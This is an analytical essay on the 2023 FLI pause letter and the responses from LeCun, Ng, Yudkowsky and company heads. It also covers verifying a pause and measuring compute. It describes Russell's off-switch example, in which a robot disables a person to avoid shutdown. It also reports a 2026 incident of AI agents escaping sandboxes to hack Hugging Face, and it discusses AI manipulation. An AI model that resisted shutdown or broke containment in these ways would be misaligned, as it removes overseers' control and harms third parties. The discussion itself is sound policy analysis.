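# The Accelerationist and Industry Reaction to the 2023 AI Pause Letter

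## The March 2023 letter and what it asked for

In the March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, asked AI laboratories to stop training their most capable systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, but no laboratory stopped. AI researchers, company heads and venture capitalists attacked the request, as did supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began on Twitter in 2022 and wanted AI built as fast as possible. Their reasons differed and sometimes conflicted. FLI's request was narrower than the letter's title suggests and in places too vague to be a workable policy, and several of the later objections depend on its exact wording.

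### GPT-4 and the people behind the letter

FLI set its threshold at GPT-4, then the newest model from OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI trained GPT-4, a large language model, on a vast quantity of text to predict the next word, then used human feedback to steer its answers towards what users want. In its announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI reported that the model scored around the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, where the previous model had scored around the bottom tenth. OpenAI also described GPT-4 as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios" and warned that it invented facts and made reasoning errors.

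OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) called the release the latest move in an "increasingly heated and fast-moving competition" between technology companies. FLI dated its letter 22 March, but it reached most readers only on 29 March, when Fortune published *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023).

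The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were among those who founded FLI in 2014. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* placed the letter in a line of thought that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned that an AI might one day acquire both the aim of destroying humanity and the power to do it. Writers in this tradition speak of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. FLI's staff drafted the text with advice from AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and from the heads of several AI-focused organisations. Everybody else first saw it when FLI asked them to sign, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023). A signature is therefore evidence that someone backed the general call, but weaker evidence that they backed any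 particular clause. FLI itself conceded that not all signatories agreed with the letter "a hundred percent".

### The text

The body of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) fits on two pages. The letter opens by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society. It accuses AI laboratories of an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that not even their creators can "understand, predict, or reliably control". It then asks whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace us, or risk losing control of our civilisation. It says such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

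Two of the letter's questions, about propaganda and lost jobs, concerned software people were already using, and the other two concerned machines nobody had built. The footnotes cover both, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Bender, a linguist, immediately rejected the association. In a comment that Kahn quoted, she wrote that the harms she had in mind "have never been about 'too powerful A.I.'"

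FLI then argued that nobody should build powerful AI until there is good reason for confidence that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, with stronger justification required for systems with larger potential effects. In a recent statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, OpenAI had said that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of the computing power used to create them. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now."

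The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". Readers who disliked state control of research therefore had reason to treat the request to governments as the real one.

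The letter called for AI laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed the protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in criminal trials. The letter did not explain how anyone could meet that standard for systems that it said nobody could predict. The OECD principle cited in a footnote is much easier to satisfy, since it asks only that AI systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". As evidence that societies can hold a technology back, the letter listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics.

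FLI also wanted AI developers to work with policymakers on a set of permanent institutions:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and similar tools, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
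- bodies able to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy"

This part got much less attention than the six-month pause, although it would have changed far more. On 12 April the Future of Life Institute (FLI) expanded it into a policy paper, *Policymaking In The Pause*. A forum post, *FLI report policymaking in the pause*, reproduces the paper's seven recommendations, which keep most of the letter's list but omit the last item, on disruption. The post's writer judged the paper by what it would do about existential risk and thought it good but "far from shovel-ready".

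### What the pause left alone

FLI wrote that it wanted "merely a stepping back" from ever-larger models that nobody understands, not a pause on AI development in general, though much of the public argument treated the letter as a call to stop AI. FLI also wrote that research should turn to making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. In the FAQ, it added that the pause would not affect products already on the market and concerned only "a very small pool of actors". A hospital using an image classifier, or a start-up building an application on GPT-4, could have carried on as before.

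As Kahn noted on the first day, the letter did not define a model's "power" or describe how anyone would verify a pause. Two days later FLI gave a partial answer, arguing that the total computation used in a training run is a good proxy for how powerful the model is, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Such a compute threshold would bind only the developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. FLI did not give a number. It could hardly have used GPT-4's, because OpenAI had kept the model's size and training computation secret, and outsiders could only estimate where "more powerful than GPT-4" began.

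### The argument in steps

The letter's case rests on three premises. Laboratories are in a race, so any that slows down alone loses its place. Nobody can reliably understand, predict or control the systems they are racing to build. And no shared safety rules exist that outsiders could check. If all three hold, the odd design of the demand makes sense. Everyone has to stop at the same time because no laboratory wants to fall behind, and the stop has to be verifiable because rivals have no reason to trust each other.

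Few people disputed that AI companies were racing. FLI believed that the companies would themselves like a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to take one. This was a guess in 2023, but it looks more plausible now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", for an international framework able to slow development.

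The second premise is partly wrong as worded. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's final training loss, a measure of how well the model predicts text, by extrapolating from models trained with 10,000 times less computation. But it also wrote that some capabilities remained hard to predict, and capabilities matter more for safety than loss does. OpenAI's control over the model was also partial. It had cut the model's tendency to answer forbidden requests by 82 per cent compared with the previous version, but users could still get round the safeguards with cleverly worded prompts.

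On the third premise, OpenAI had done some safety work, bringing in more than 50 outside experts to attack the model before release. But it did this on its own terms, and the letter's complaint was about the lack of shared rules.

The letter's argument gives no reason why six months would be enough to write the protocols, let alone to set up regulators, and FLI admitted that the wider programme would "undoubtedly take longer". It said it hoped a pause would let the companies coordinate and would "help channel the political will" for the rest.

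### Who signed

The letter had more than 1,100 signatures when it became news on 29 March, 27,565 by 5 May, and over 30,000 by September. These figures are imprecise because the letter leaked onto social media before FLI was ready, and some people added the names of others who had never signed, as a joke or out of spite. FLI then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

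The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. John Hopfield, a pioneer of neural networks, also signed, as did the economist Daron Acemoglu, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Elon Musk signed too, though critics questioned his motives because of his history with OpenAI. Two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, added their names, along with a few researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, whose training runs the letter was chiefly about, did not sign.

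People signed the letter for different reasons. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signatories to record some of them in *Why They're Worried*, a student paper from MIT. Bengio explained publicly, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, that he signed because of an unexpected acceleration in AI development and wanted to alert the public. He would probably not have signed a year earlier.

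### The objection that it asked for too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superhuman AI for some twenty years, refused to sign for the opposite reason to most critics. He thought the letter understated the danger, though he wrote in TIME on 29 March that a six-month moratorium "would be better than no moratorium". The letter mentioned losing control but never used the word "extinction". Yudkowsky expected that if anyone built a smarter-than-human AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He thought that making such a system safe might well take thirty years or more, and that there would be no second attempt if the first failed.

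Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed with FLI that no one could leave the AI race unilaterally, but he proposed a very different remedy. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He called on states to shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computation anyone may use for training, lowering the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. He also wanted them to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

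Critics read this as a call for violence, and some as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied within two days that he meant the lawful force used to enforce any treaty, and that the nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the country whose data centre was hit. He did not expect anyone to adopt the plan. It was useful to the debate mostly because it spelled out what a "verifiable" pause might require if a state refused to join, which FLI had not done.

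### The rest of 2023

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of several AI companies, answered the letter on 7 April with an online discussion titled *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023).

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says the signatories wanted the risk of human extinction from AI treated as "a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of the laboratories did sign: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) put the total at more than 350 and noted that LeCun was not among them; nor was any leader from Meta. The new statement named a graver danger than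 the pause letter had, but it did not ask anyone to stop doing anything. The two lists of signatories show that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei differed from FLI less over the danger than over what to do about it.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October. The six-month pause that the letter had asked for would have ended on 22 September. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work was "still charging ahead". Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter's backers had damaged their standing with the developers they needed to persuade.

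Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause" and had wanted to let people voice their fears without being branded Luddites. The FAQ of 31 March already had the line about political will, which suggests this was not just hindsight. The letter's critics mostly judged it as a policy, and as a policy it failed completely. It did better as a way of starting an argument, though how much better is unclear, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have put AI in front of legislators anyway. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) counted the European Union's AI Act among the advances of the following year, but the Act was in draft long before the letter. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, said of the companies, "If anything they have sped up."

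## Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng's case for regulating products and not research

When the pause letter appeared, Yann LeCun tweeted, "Nope. I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise." He later deleted the tweet, according to *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of 'Powerful' AI* (Yao, 2023). On 7 April he explained his disagreement in a YouTube discussion with Andrew Ng, which VentureBeat reported drew thousands of viewers. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. His employer, Meta, was developing its own language models. Ng had helped start the Google Brain research group and the online course company Coursera.

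In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023), a letter to his newsletter's readers, Ng summarized their case. He argued that the pause letter's fears were unrealistic, that a pause was unworkable unless governments imposed it, which would be worse, and that it would delay useful inventions for little gain. Neither man thought AI was harmless. Ng listed bias, job losses and concentrated power among its real problems, and LeCun wanted systems that were more controllable and factually accurate. They disagreed with FLI about what to regulate. LeCun wanted governments to regulate AI products but not research.

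### Research and products

LeCun said that calling for a delay in research struck him as "a new wave of obscurantism", meaning a deliberate effort to keep people from knowledge. He argued that engineers make technology safer by learning more about it, so a government that slows research also slows progress on safety. He thought governments should regulate products, as they already do with drugs, cars and aeroplanes, because products reach the public and can hurt people.

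A viewer asked what would justify a pause. LeCun answered that if a small trial of a product revealed real, not imagined, harm, the company should stop deploying that product, but nobody should ban AI research in response. He cited the history of the car, in which people improved the brakes and added seat belts and traffic signals over time.

It is unclear, though, whether the letter's target counts as research or product development under LeCun's distinction. Later in the same discussion he complained that OpenAI had stopped being a research laboratory and no longer revealed how its systems worked. "This is product development," he said. "It's not AI R&D." He conceded that whether to stop product development was a fair question. By that description, he was prepared to let governments regulate a training run for GPT-4's successor. The charge of obscurantism would suit a ban on studying neural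 networks, but FLI wanted to halt only a handful of very large training runs. The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing. LeCun would have a regulator step in when a system reaches the public, whereas FLI wanted somebody to step in before the company trained it.

LeCun also said that "you don't regulate R&D". But societies do regulate some research, and the letter had listed human cloning among its examples. In June 2023 Bengio added nuclear material in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, his replies to sceptics, and pointed out that universities have ethics boards for the same reason.

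### Asilomar, and harm from inside the laboratory

Ng agreed with LeCun "almost entirely" about leaving research alone, with one exception. He thought biologists had been right to adopt containment rules for experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. They adopted the rules in 1975 at a conference at Asilomar in California, which supporters of the pause cited as a model. Some of the biologists were working with monkey viruses and might have created a disease that escaped and spread, and a government can't shut down a pathogen that has escaped.

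He saw no comparable path for AI. Someone would first have to build AGI, which he expected to take decades. The AGI would then have to outwit billions of people who did not want it to hurt them, a scenario he called implausible "for decades or maybe centuries". Governments could also order companies to shut down their servers.

Ng seems not to have noticed how much this concession weakens his argument. If limits on research are right whenever laboratory work could plausibly injure people outside, then the line between research and products depends on a factual judgement rather than a principle, namely that an unreleased AI model cannot do that kind of damage.

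Bengio disputed the judgement. He argued that an AI could be dangerous without beating people at everything, because skill with language might be enough to manipulate people or pay them to act for it. He also argued that it could be hard to switch off, because software is easy to copy, the AI's abilities might grow quickly or without anyone noticing, and people who depended on it might resist.

In 2023 these were only scenarios, but in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called this and similar incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the sealed computing environments meant to contain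 them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

He may well be right about the cause, since the incident can be explained without a machine that has ambitions of its own. But it still counts against a rule that covers only products, because the agents did their damage from what should have been a sealed environment, and a regulator who waited for a product launch would have been too late. The agents needed only a badly built sandbox, not the ability to outwit billions of people. The natural remedy is a containment standard for laboratories, like the one the biologists at Asilomar wrote.

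### The printing press

LeCun's main historical argument compared AI to the printing press. He said the Catholic Church resisted the press because it thought printing would destroy society, "and it did". Printing let people read the Bible for themselves, which helped create Protestantism and led to a couple of centuries of religious wars in Europe. But it also spread science, rationalism and democracy, and LeCun judged the overall effect good. He said the Ottoman Empire stopped the press for fear of religious and political dissent, and its lands, once dominant in mathematics and science, became an intellectual backwater. He expected AI to amplify human intelligence as printing had, so he saw no reason to stop it.

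LeCun's comparison has force as an argument against suppressing a technology for generations. But FLI had asked for a six-month pause, so the comparison only applies if a short pause would turn into a long ban, and LeCun did not argue that it would.

A second difference is that a printing press copies what people give it, while Bengio worried about systems that pursue goals and might design more capable successors. He did not think we could infer much about such systems from humanity having survived earlier inventions. In July 2024, after several debates with LeCun, he returned to the question of delayed benefits in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He granted that AI might double human life expectancy, but he did not think this was worth a real risk of everyone dying, and he would rather find the cure for cancer a little later. His argument holds only if the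 risk is more than negligible, which LeCun denies, and the printing press comparison cannot settle whether it is. LeCun was still using the comparison in February 2026, in an interview that Business Today published as *Yann LeCun On Why AI Is Power, Not Intelligence* (2026).

### Safety work before there is a design

LeCun also argued that it was too early to work on the safety of human-level AI because nobody had a blueprint for it. He asked how anyone could design seat belts for a car that does not exist, or a safe jet engine before the invention of the aeroplane. In Paris that June, he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Engineers had not yet invented the turbojet, and they later made it extremely reliable. In the same talk, he said of advanced AI that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Taylor, 2023,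 *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*).

Bengio wrote that he "used to think exactly like this". He changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to shorten his estimate of the time left before superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. He also thought the comparison with early aviation was out of date because the technology already had more than 100 million users. His better point is that some precautions, such as licensing, audits, monitoring and tests for dangerous abilities, do not depend on a system's design. Similarly, people proposed controls on atomic power in the 1910s, decades before anyone built a reactor, and the international rules on biological agents do not name every pathogen they cover. In 2024 he added that laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place, while nobody knows when AGI will arrive.

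LeCun is right that engineers cannot design a seat belt for a car that does not yet exist, but he is wrong to apply the same reasoning to inspectors. A government can set up an agency and require companies to report what they are building while the future technology is still unknown.

LeCun's comparison with cars and jet engines also assumes that people can recover from failures. Manufacturers improved both by studying crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people and left others able to learn from it. Anyone who thinks the first serious failure of a superhuman AI might be unrecoverable will not accept that method, and LeCun's examples give no reason to rule out such a failure. Bengio responded to the idea that people would simply not build an unsafe system by citing the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, which went ahead despite some uncertainty about whether it would ignite the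 atmosphere.

### Designed objectives and the wish to dominate

LeCun expected future AI systems to work differently from ChatGPT, which writes by predicting one word after another. He thought new ideas would lead to far more controllable machines, and that engineers would give them explicit objectives in line with human values. He said it was very unlikely that people would be clever enough to build a superintelligent machine but too stupid to give it good objectives.

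LeCun also argued that a machine would not try to dominate people unless it wanted to. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had made this argument four years earlier in a *Scientific American* article, "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that humans want to dominate others because we evolved as a social species, in which rank matters. Species that don't live in groups don't need this drive and lack it; LeCun's example elsewhere was the orangutan. Machines did not evolve in groups either, so they will have the drive only if somebody builds it in, and we can design them to be submissive.

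Stuart Russell had already answered this in 2019, in a Facebook argument with LeCun, Zador and Bengio about the article. He described a toy problem in which a robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot can press a button that disables the person first. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is *p*, the robot can expect a reward of 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is the better choice for any *p* above zero, even though nobody has given the robot an instinct for power or survival. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to stay switched on and to gain control.

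Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. LeCun objected that only a very foolish engineer would leave out a safeguard. Both replies amount to adding a penalty, *c*, for pressing the button, so that the robot presses it only when *p* is greater than *c*. A large enough penalty removes the danger. Russell's example still refutes the claim that a machine needs an evolved urge to dominate before it has a reason to attack people, though it does not show that real machines will do so. LeCun's case then depends entirely on engineers setting the penalties correctly.

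In the same exchange, LeCun offered Facebook as evidence that people can correct bad objectives. He said it had stopped optimising for clicks, and later stopped optimising for time spent on the site, once the bad effects became clear. Russell thought this proved his own point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both readings are fair, since people do correct bad objectives but do so after the damage. Bengio suggested at the time that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell might not.

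By 2024 Bengio could explain more exactly why good objectives are hard to write. A developer gives an AI a goal and safety instructions in ordinary language, which can only approximate what the developer means. If the AI can't reach the goal without breaching the instructions on some reading, a capable system will look for a reading that satisfies the words but defeats their purpose, much as a company's lawyers look for loopholes in tax law. Legislators close loopholes as they find them, but Bengio doubted that people would get many chances to do so with an AI cleverer than the lawyers. He also pointed out that engineers design how a modern AI learns rather than writing its behaviour, and that what it learns is largely opaque to them.

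This last point weakens LeCun's case the most, because his reassurance was about machines that nobody had built, with objectives that engineers specify, and the leading companies have carried on with language models. If a dangerous system comes out of that work, his reassurance won't apply to it. Bengio has meanwhile proposed a design of his own. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, and that could monitor systems that do. That autumn, he was still warning that companies might create machines with "preservation goals" of their own (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The two old friends agree that AI needs a different design but disagree about how much harm the present one could do first.

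### Twenty-two thousand years of reading

LeCun's confidence that there was time came from his low opinion of language models. People mistake fluency for intelligence, he said. The models had learned almost entirely from text and so had only a superficial grasp of reality, which is why they produced convincing nonsense. They could repeat plans they had stored but "can't really plan", and making them bigger would not get them to human-level intelligence. He did expect machines to match people in every domain within the next few decades, but by another route. (Ng, who guessed at 30 to 50 years, doubted that a pause of six months could matter much on a journey of that length.)

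To show how strangely these models learn, LeCun said that they trained on roughly a trillion words, which would take a person reading eight hours a day about 22,000 years to finish. His figures imply a reading speed of about 260 words a minute, which is ordinary. The trillion is a rough figure, since OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, but even a tenth of that text would take 2,200 years.

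The figure shows that language models need vastly more text than people do to become fluent, which supports LeCun's conclusion that they learn in a different way. It does not justify any conclusion about how capable they could become, because the amount of practice a learner needs does not determine the level it can reach. The same figure can even be a reason for worry, since Bengio counted it as an advantage of computers that they can spread learning across many machines and take in the whole internet, which no human could do in a lifetime.

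LeCun added that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while fully self-driving cars did not exist. But the teenager already has some 17 years' experience of how objects move, and LeCun has since built an argument on this. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in Paris in July 2026 he contended that a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot has from all the text online. This argument is better than the one about reading, and partly undercuts it. If the child has taken in more of the world than the chatbot, the 22,000 years suggest that text is a poor source of knowledge about physical things, however much of it there is, rather than that machines waste their data.

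### How the claims have fared

LeCun has staked his career on that view. He told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in November 2025 that he was leaving after 12 years, and he is now executive chairman of a start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, while keeping his chair at New York University, according to LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) put the company's funding at $1.03 billion. AMI is developing "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves and predict the effects of actions. The approach is still unproven, and Tech Times also reported that research papers from LeCun's own circle in May 2026 showed current world models to be brittle. But others are now making the same bet. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026)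 described world models as the next frontier for computer scientists frustrated with the limits of chatbots.

LeCun's forecast about language models has held up in part. In Seoul in October 2026, he could still say that nobody had built a car that drives itself anywhere, in all conditions, or a robot that does a new task without training. But he has had to concede a good deal about what the models can do. In February he called them "incredibly useful" and acknowledged that AI can pass the bar exam and excel at mathematical olympiads, as Gairola (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*. In Seoul he granted that they do very well at programming and mathematics. He explained that these tasks have predictable sequences, unlike most of what happens in the real world, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of the speech.

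The explanation is weak. An olympiad contestant has to find their own route to a proof, and an agent that breaks into another company's systems has to string many steps together. LeCun's 2023 claim that these models cannot plan has failed. His claim about the physical world has held up much better, but it is less reassuring than he thinks, since a system confined to computers can still do serious harm through them.

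Even so, LeCun told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and in May he had called such fears "extremely destructive", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). His reasons have shifted a little, however. In 2023 he said that safety work was premature because the machine did not exist. He now blames the OpenAI incident on leaky sandboxes and poor oversight, and says that many AI laboratories do not understand cybersecurity, which amounts to describing safety work that somebody should already have done.

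Ng's position has changed less. In December 2023 he told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), published in The Batch, he again called takeover scenarios closer to science fiction than to science, and he used nearly the same words on television in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, compared his statements over the three years and found that the wording had "barely moved". Constantin also noted that European law no longer follows Ng's recommendation to put risks such as cyberattacks and disinformation first. The European Union's AI Act lists them in the same paragraph as loss of control over AI.

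## Why company heads said a pause could not work

LeCun and Ng thought the letter exaggerated the danger, while several heads of technology companies accepted that AI carried serious risks but objected to a pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the statement on extinction risk two months after the letter. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would not rule out that AI could destroy humanity. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, had just written that the world needed "rules of the road" for the technology.

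These objections combine three claims that people often treated as one: that no company will stop alone, that nobody can check whether the others have stopped, and that nobody can say which systems count as "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI replied that only a few companies could train at that scale, and that training computation is a good proxy for power. Those replies address the measurement problem fairly well but the checking problem poorly.

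### Stopping alone

On the podcast Hard Fork on 31 March, the interviewer asked Pichai why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to pause. "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" he replied (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*). He saw no effective way to pause without governments. He also called it "sort of a collective action problem" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*).

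Suppose each of two laboratories would most like to continue while the other pauses, because it would then take the lead. Its second choice is for both to pause, its third is for both to continue, and its last is to pause alone. Each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue even though they would both have preferred a joint pause.

FLI had designed its request around this problem, and its fallback, like Pichai's proposal, was government action. Pichai differed mainly in wanting regulation rather than a moratorium, and in thinking that people should "take our time" over it.

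Gates told Reuters a few days later that he did not think "asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges". *'It won't solve the challenges'* (Pringle, 2023) also quoted him wondering who could stop, whether every country would agree to stop, and why they should. The first remark does not apply to the letter, which had asked for a pause by "all key actors". The question about countries is fair, and in practice it concerns China. According to Business Insider, Reid Hoffman made the same point more scornfully in September at the CogX technology festival in London, mocking the idea that FLI could issue a letter and "every human being is going to stop".

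Companies do stop for a while when it suits them or when something frightens them, so the prediction that "no company will stop alone" is too strong. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's CEO Says Company Isn't Training GPT-5 and 'Won't For Some Time'*, which cited The Verge. In July 2026, OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, Axios reported.

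A more careful version of the claim is that stopping alone achieves little. Anthropic argued this in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, writing that a pause by one laboratory "is achievable immediately" but would mostly change who is in front. It added that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, which no company head had offered in reply to the letter. Any of the laboratories could have made this offer in 2023 with little disadvantage to itself, because the offer would have taken effect only once its rivals had stopped too.

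The "Pacing the Frontier" petition of July 2026 rests on the same reasoning that Pichai gave in 2023 for not committing to a pause, that it would need governments. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The signatories asked only for Washington to help build the tools that a slowdown would need, and did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

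### Checking that others have stopped

The letter did not explain how to verify a pause. Inspectors would at least know whom to watch, given FLI's point about the "very small pool of actors", and the hardware is hard to hide. *Compute-intensive models*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, puts GPT-4's training at 25,000 specialised chips and that of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 57,000. But nobody can tell from outside a data centre whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

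Altman's remark about GPT-5 shows how little outsiders knew about OpenAI's work. He was correcting an earlier draft of the letter, which had said that OpenAI was training GPT-5. If he was right, FLI had been wrong about a closely watched laboratory even after consulting leading AI scientists. The public had only Altman's word that the draft was wrong.

The problem looks no easier three years later. Anthropic wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", that the chips and data they need have many other uses, and that a developer who cheats while the others pause could take the lead. It cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify each other's restraint, but noted that such arrangements took decades to build. It also thought that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who settles disputes. FLI's letter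 had specified only a minimum length. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, concedes that verification could also leak sensitive information.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a way around part of the difficulty. A government could require companies to use all their computing power for inference, which means running finished models for users. Inspectors could then check whether a company's sales accounted for its chips, and ask questions if they did not, without having to work out what a secret program was doing. Nobody has tried this, and it would work only where a government could send inspectors.

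The company heads had a good case that a pause would be hard to verify, but they barely argued it. Pichai came closest when he said it was "not fully clear to me how you would do something like that today".

### Where to put a pause

Altman's main complaint, made at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 April, was that the letter "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause", though he agreed with parts of its thrust, Business Insider reported. He said OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4's safety between the end of its training and its release. He did not explain what the missing nuance was, but this example suggests that he wanted the delay to come after training, whereas FLI wanted it before. LeCun held a similar position. The Hugging Face break-in counts against both, because one of the two models responsible was, according to Nolan, a research prototype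 that OpenAI had never meant to release.

Hoffman went further and argued that a pause would make AI less safe, because larger models "train to align better with human interests" (quoted in TweakTown's *LinkedIn co-founder comes out against Elon Musk and his mentality towards AI*). GPT-4 gave this some support in 2023, since it refused forbidden requests far more reliably than the model before it. But Altman said OpenAI had worked on GPT-4's safety for months after training it, so the improvement cannot be due to size alone. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He would have had no reason to write that if greater scale reliably made models safer.

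Hoffman also compared the pause to refusing to drive until cars had seat belts and crumple zones, and said that in that case his audience "would've all arrived here in horses and carriages". The comparison does not fit, because FLI's pause would have left existing models in use and held back only more powerful ones.

His charge of "virtue signaling", made to Axios, was about motives, not about whether a pause could work. He thought the letter implied that only people who wanted a pause cared about humanity, and he said, "It hurts the cause." He was partly right about the signatories. Elon Musk admitted in June 2023 that he had never expected anyone to agree to the pause and had wanted to say it "for the record", and Tegmark had not expected one either. Pichai had guessed as much in March, when he called the letter a conversation starter, and he thought its spirit was good.

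### Measuring "more powerful than GPT-4"

Pringle noted that nobody could tell whether the letter covered things like Tesla's robots or its chips for self-driving cars. FLI's answer was to measure the total computation used in a training run, which would have settled such questions. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single step of arithmetic on a computer. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of the model's parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it reads in training. For Google's PaLM 2, which reportedly had 340 billion parameters and read 3.6 trillion tokens, this gives about 7.3 trillion trillion operations. The developer knows these figures exactly, but outsiders have to estimate them from leaks, hardware and test scores.

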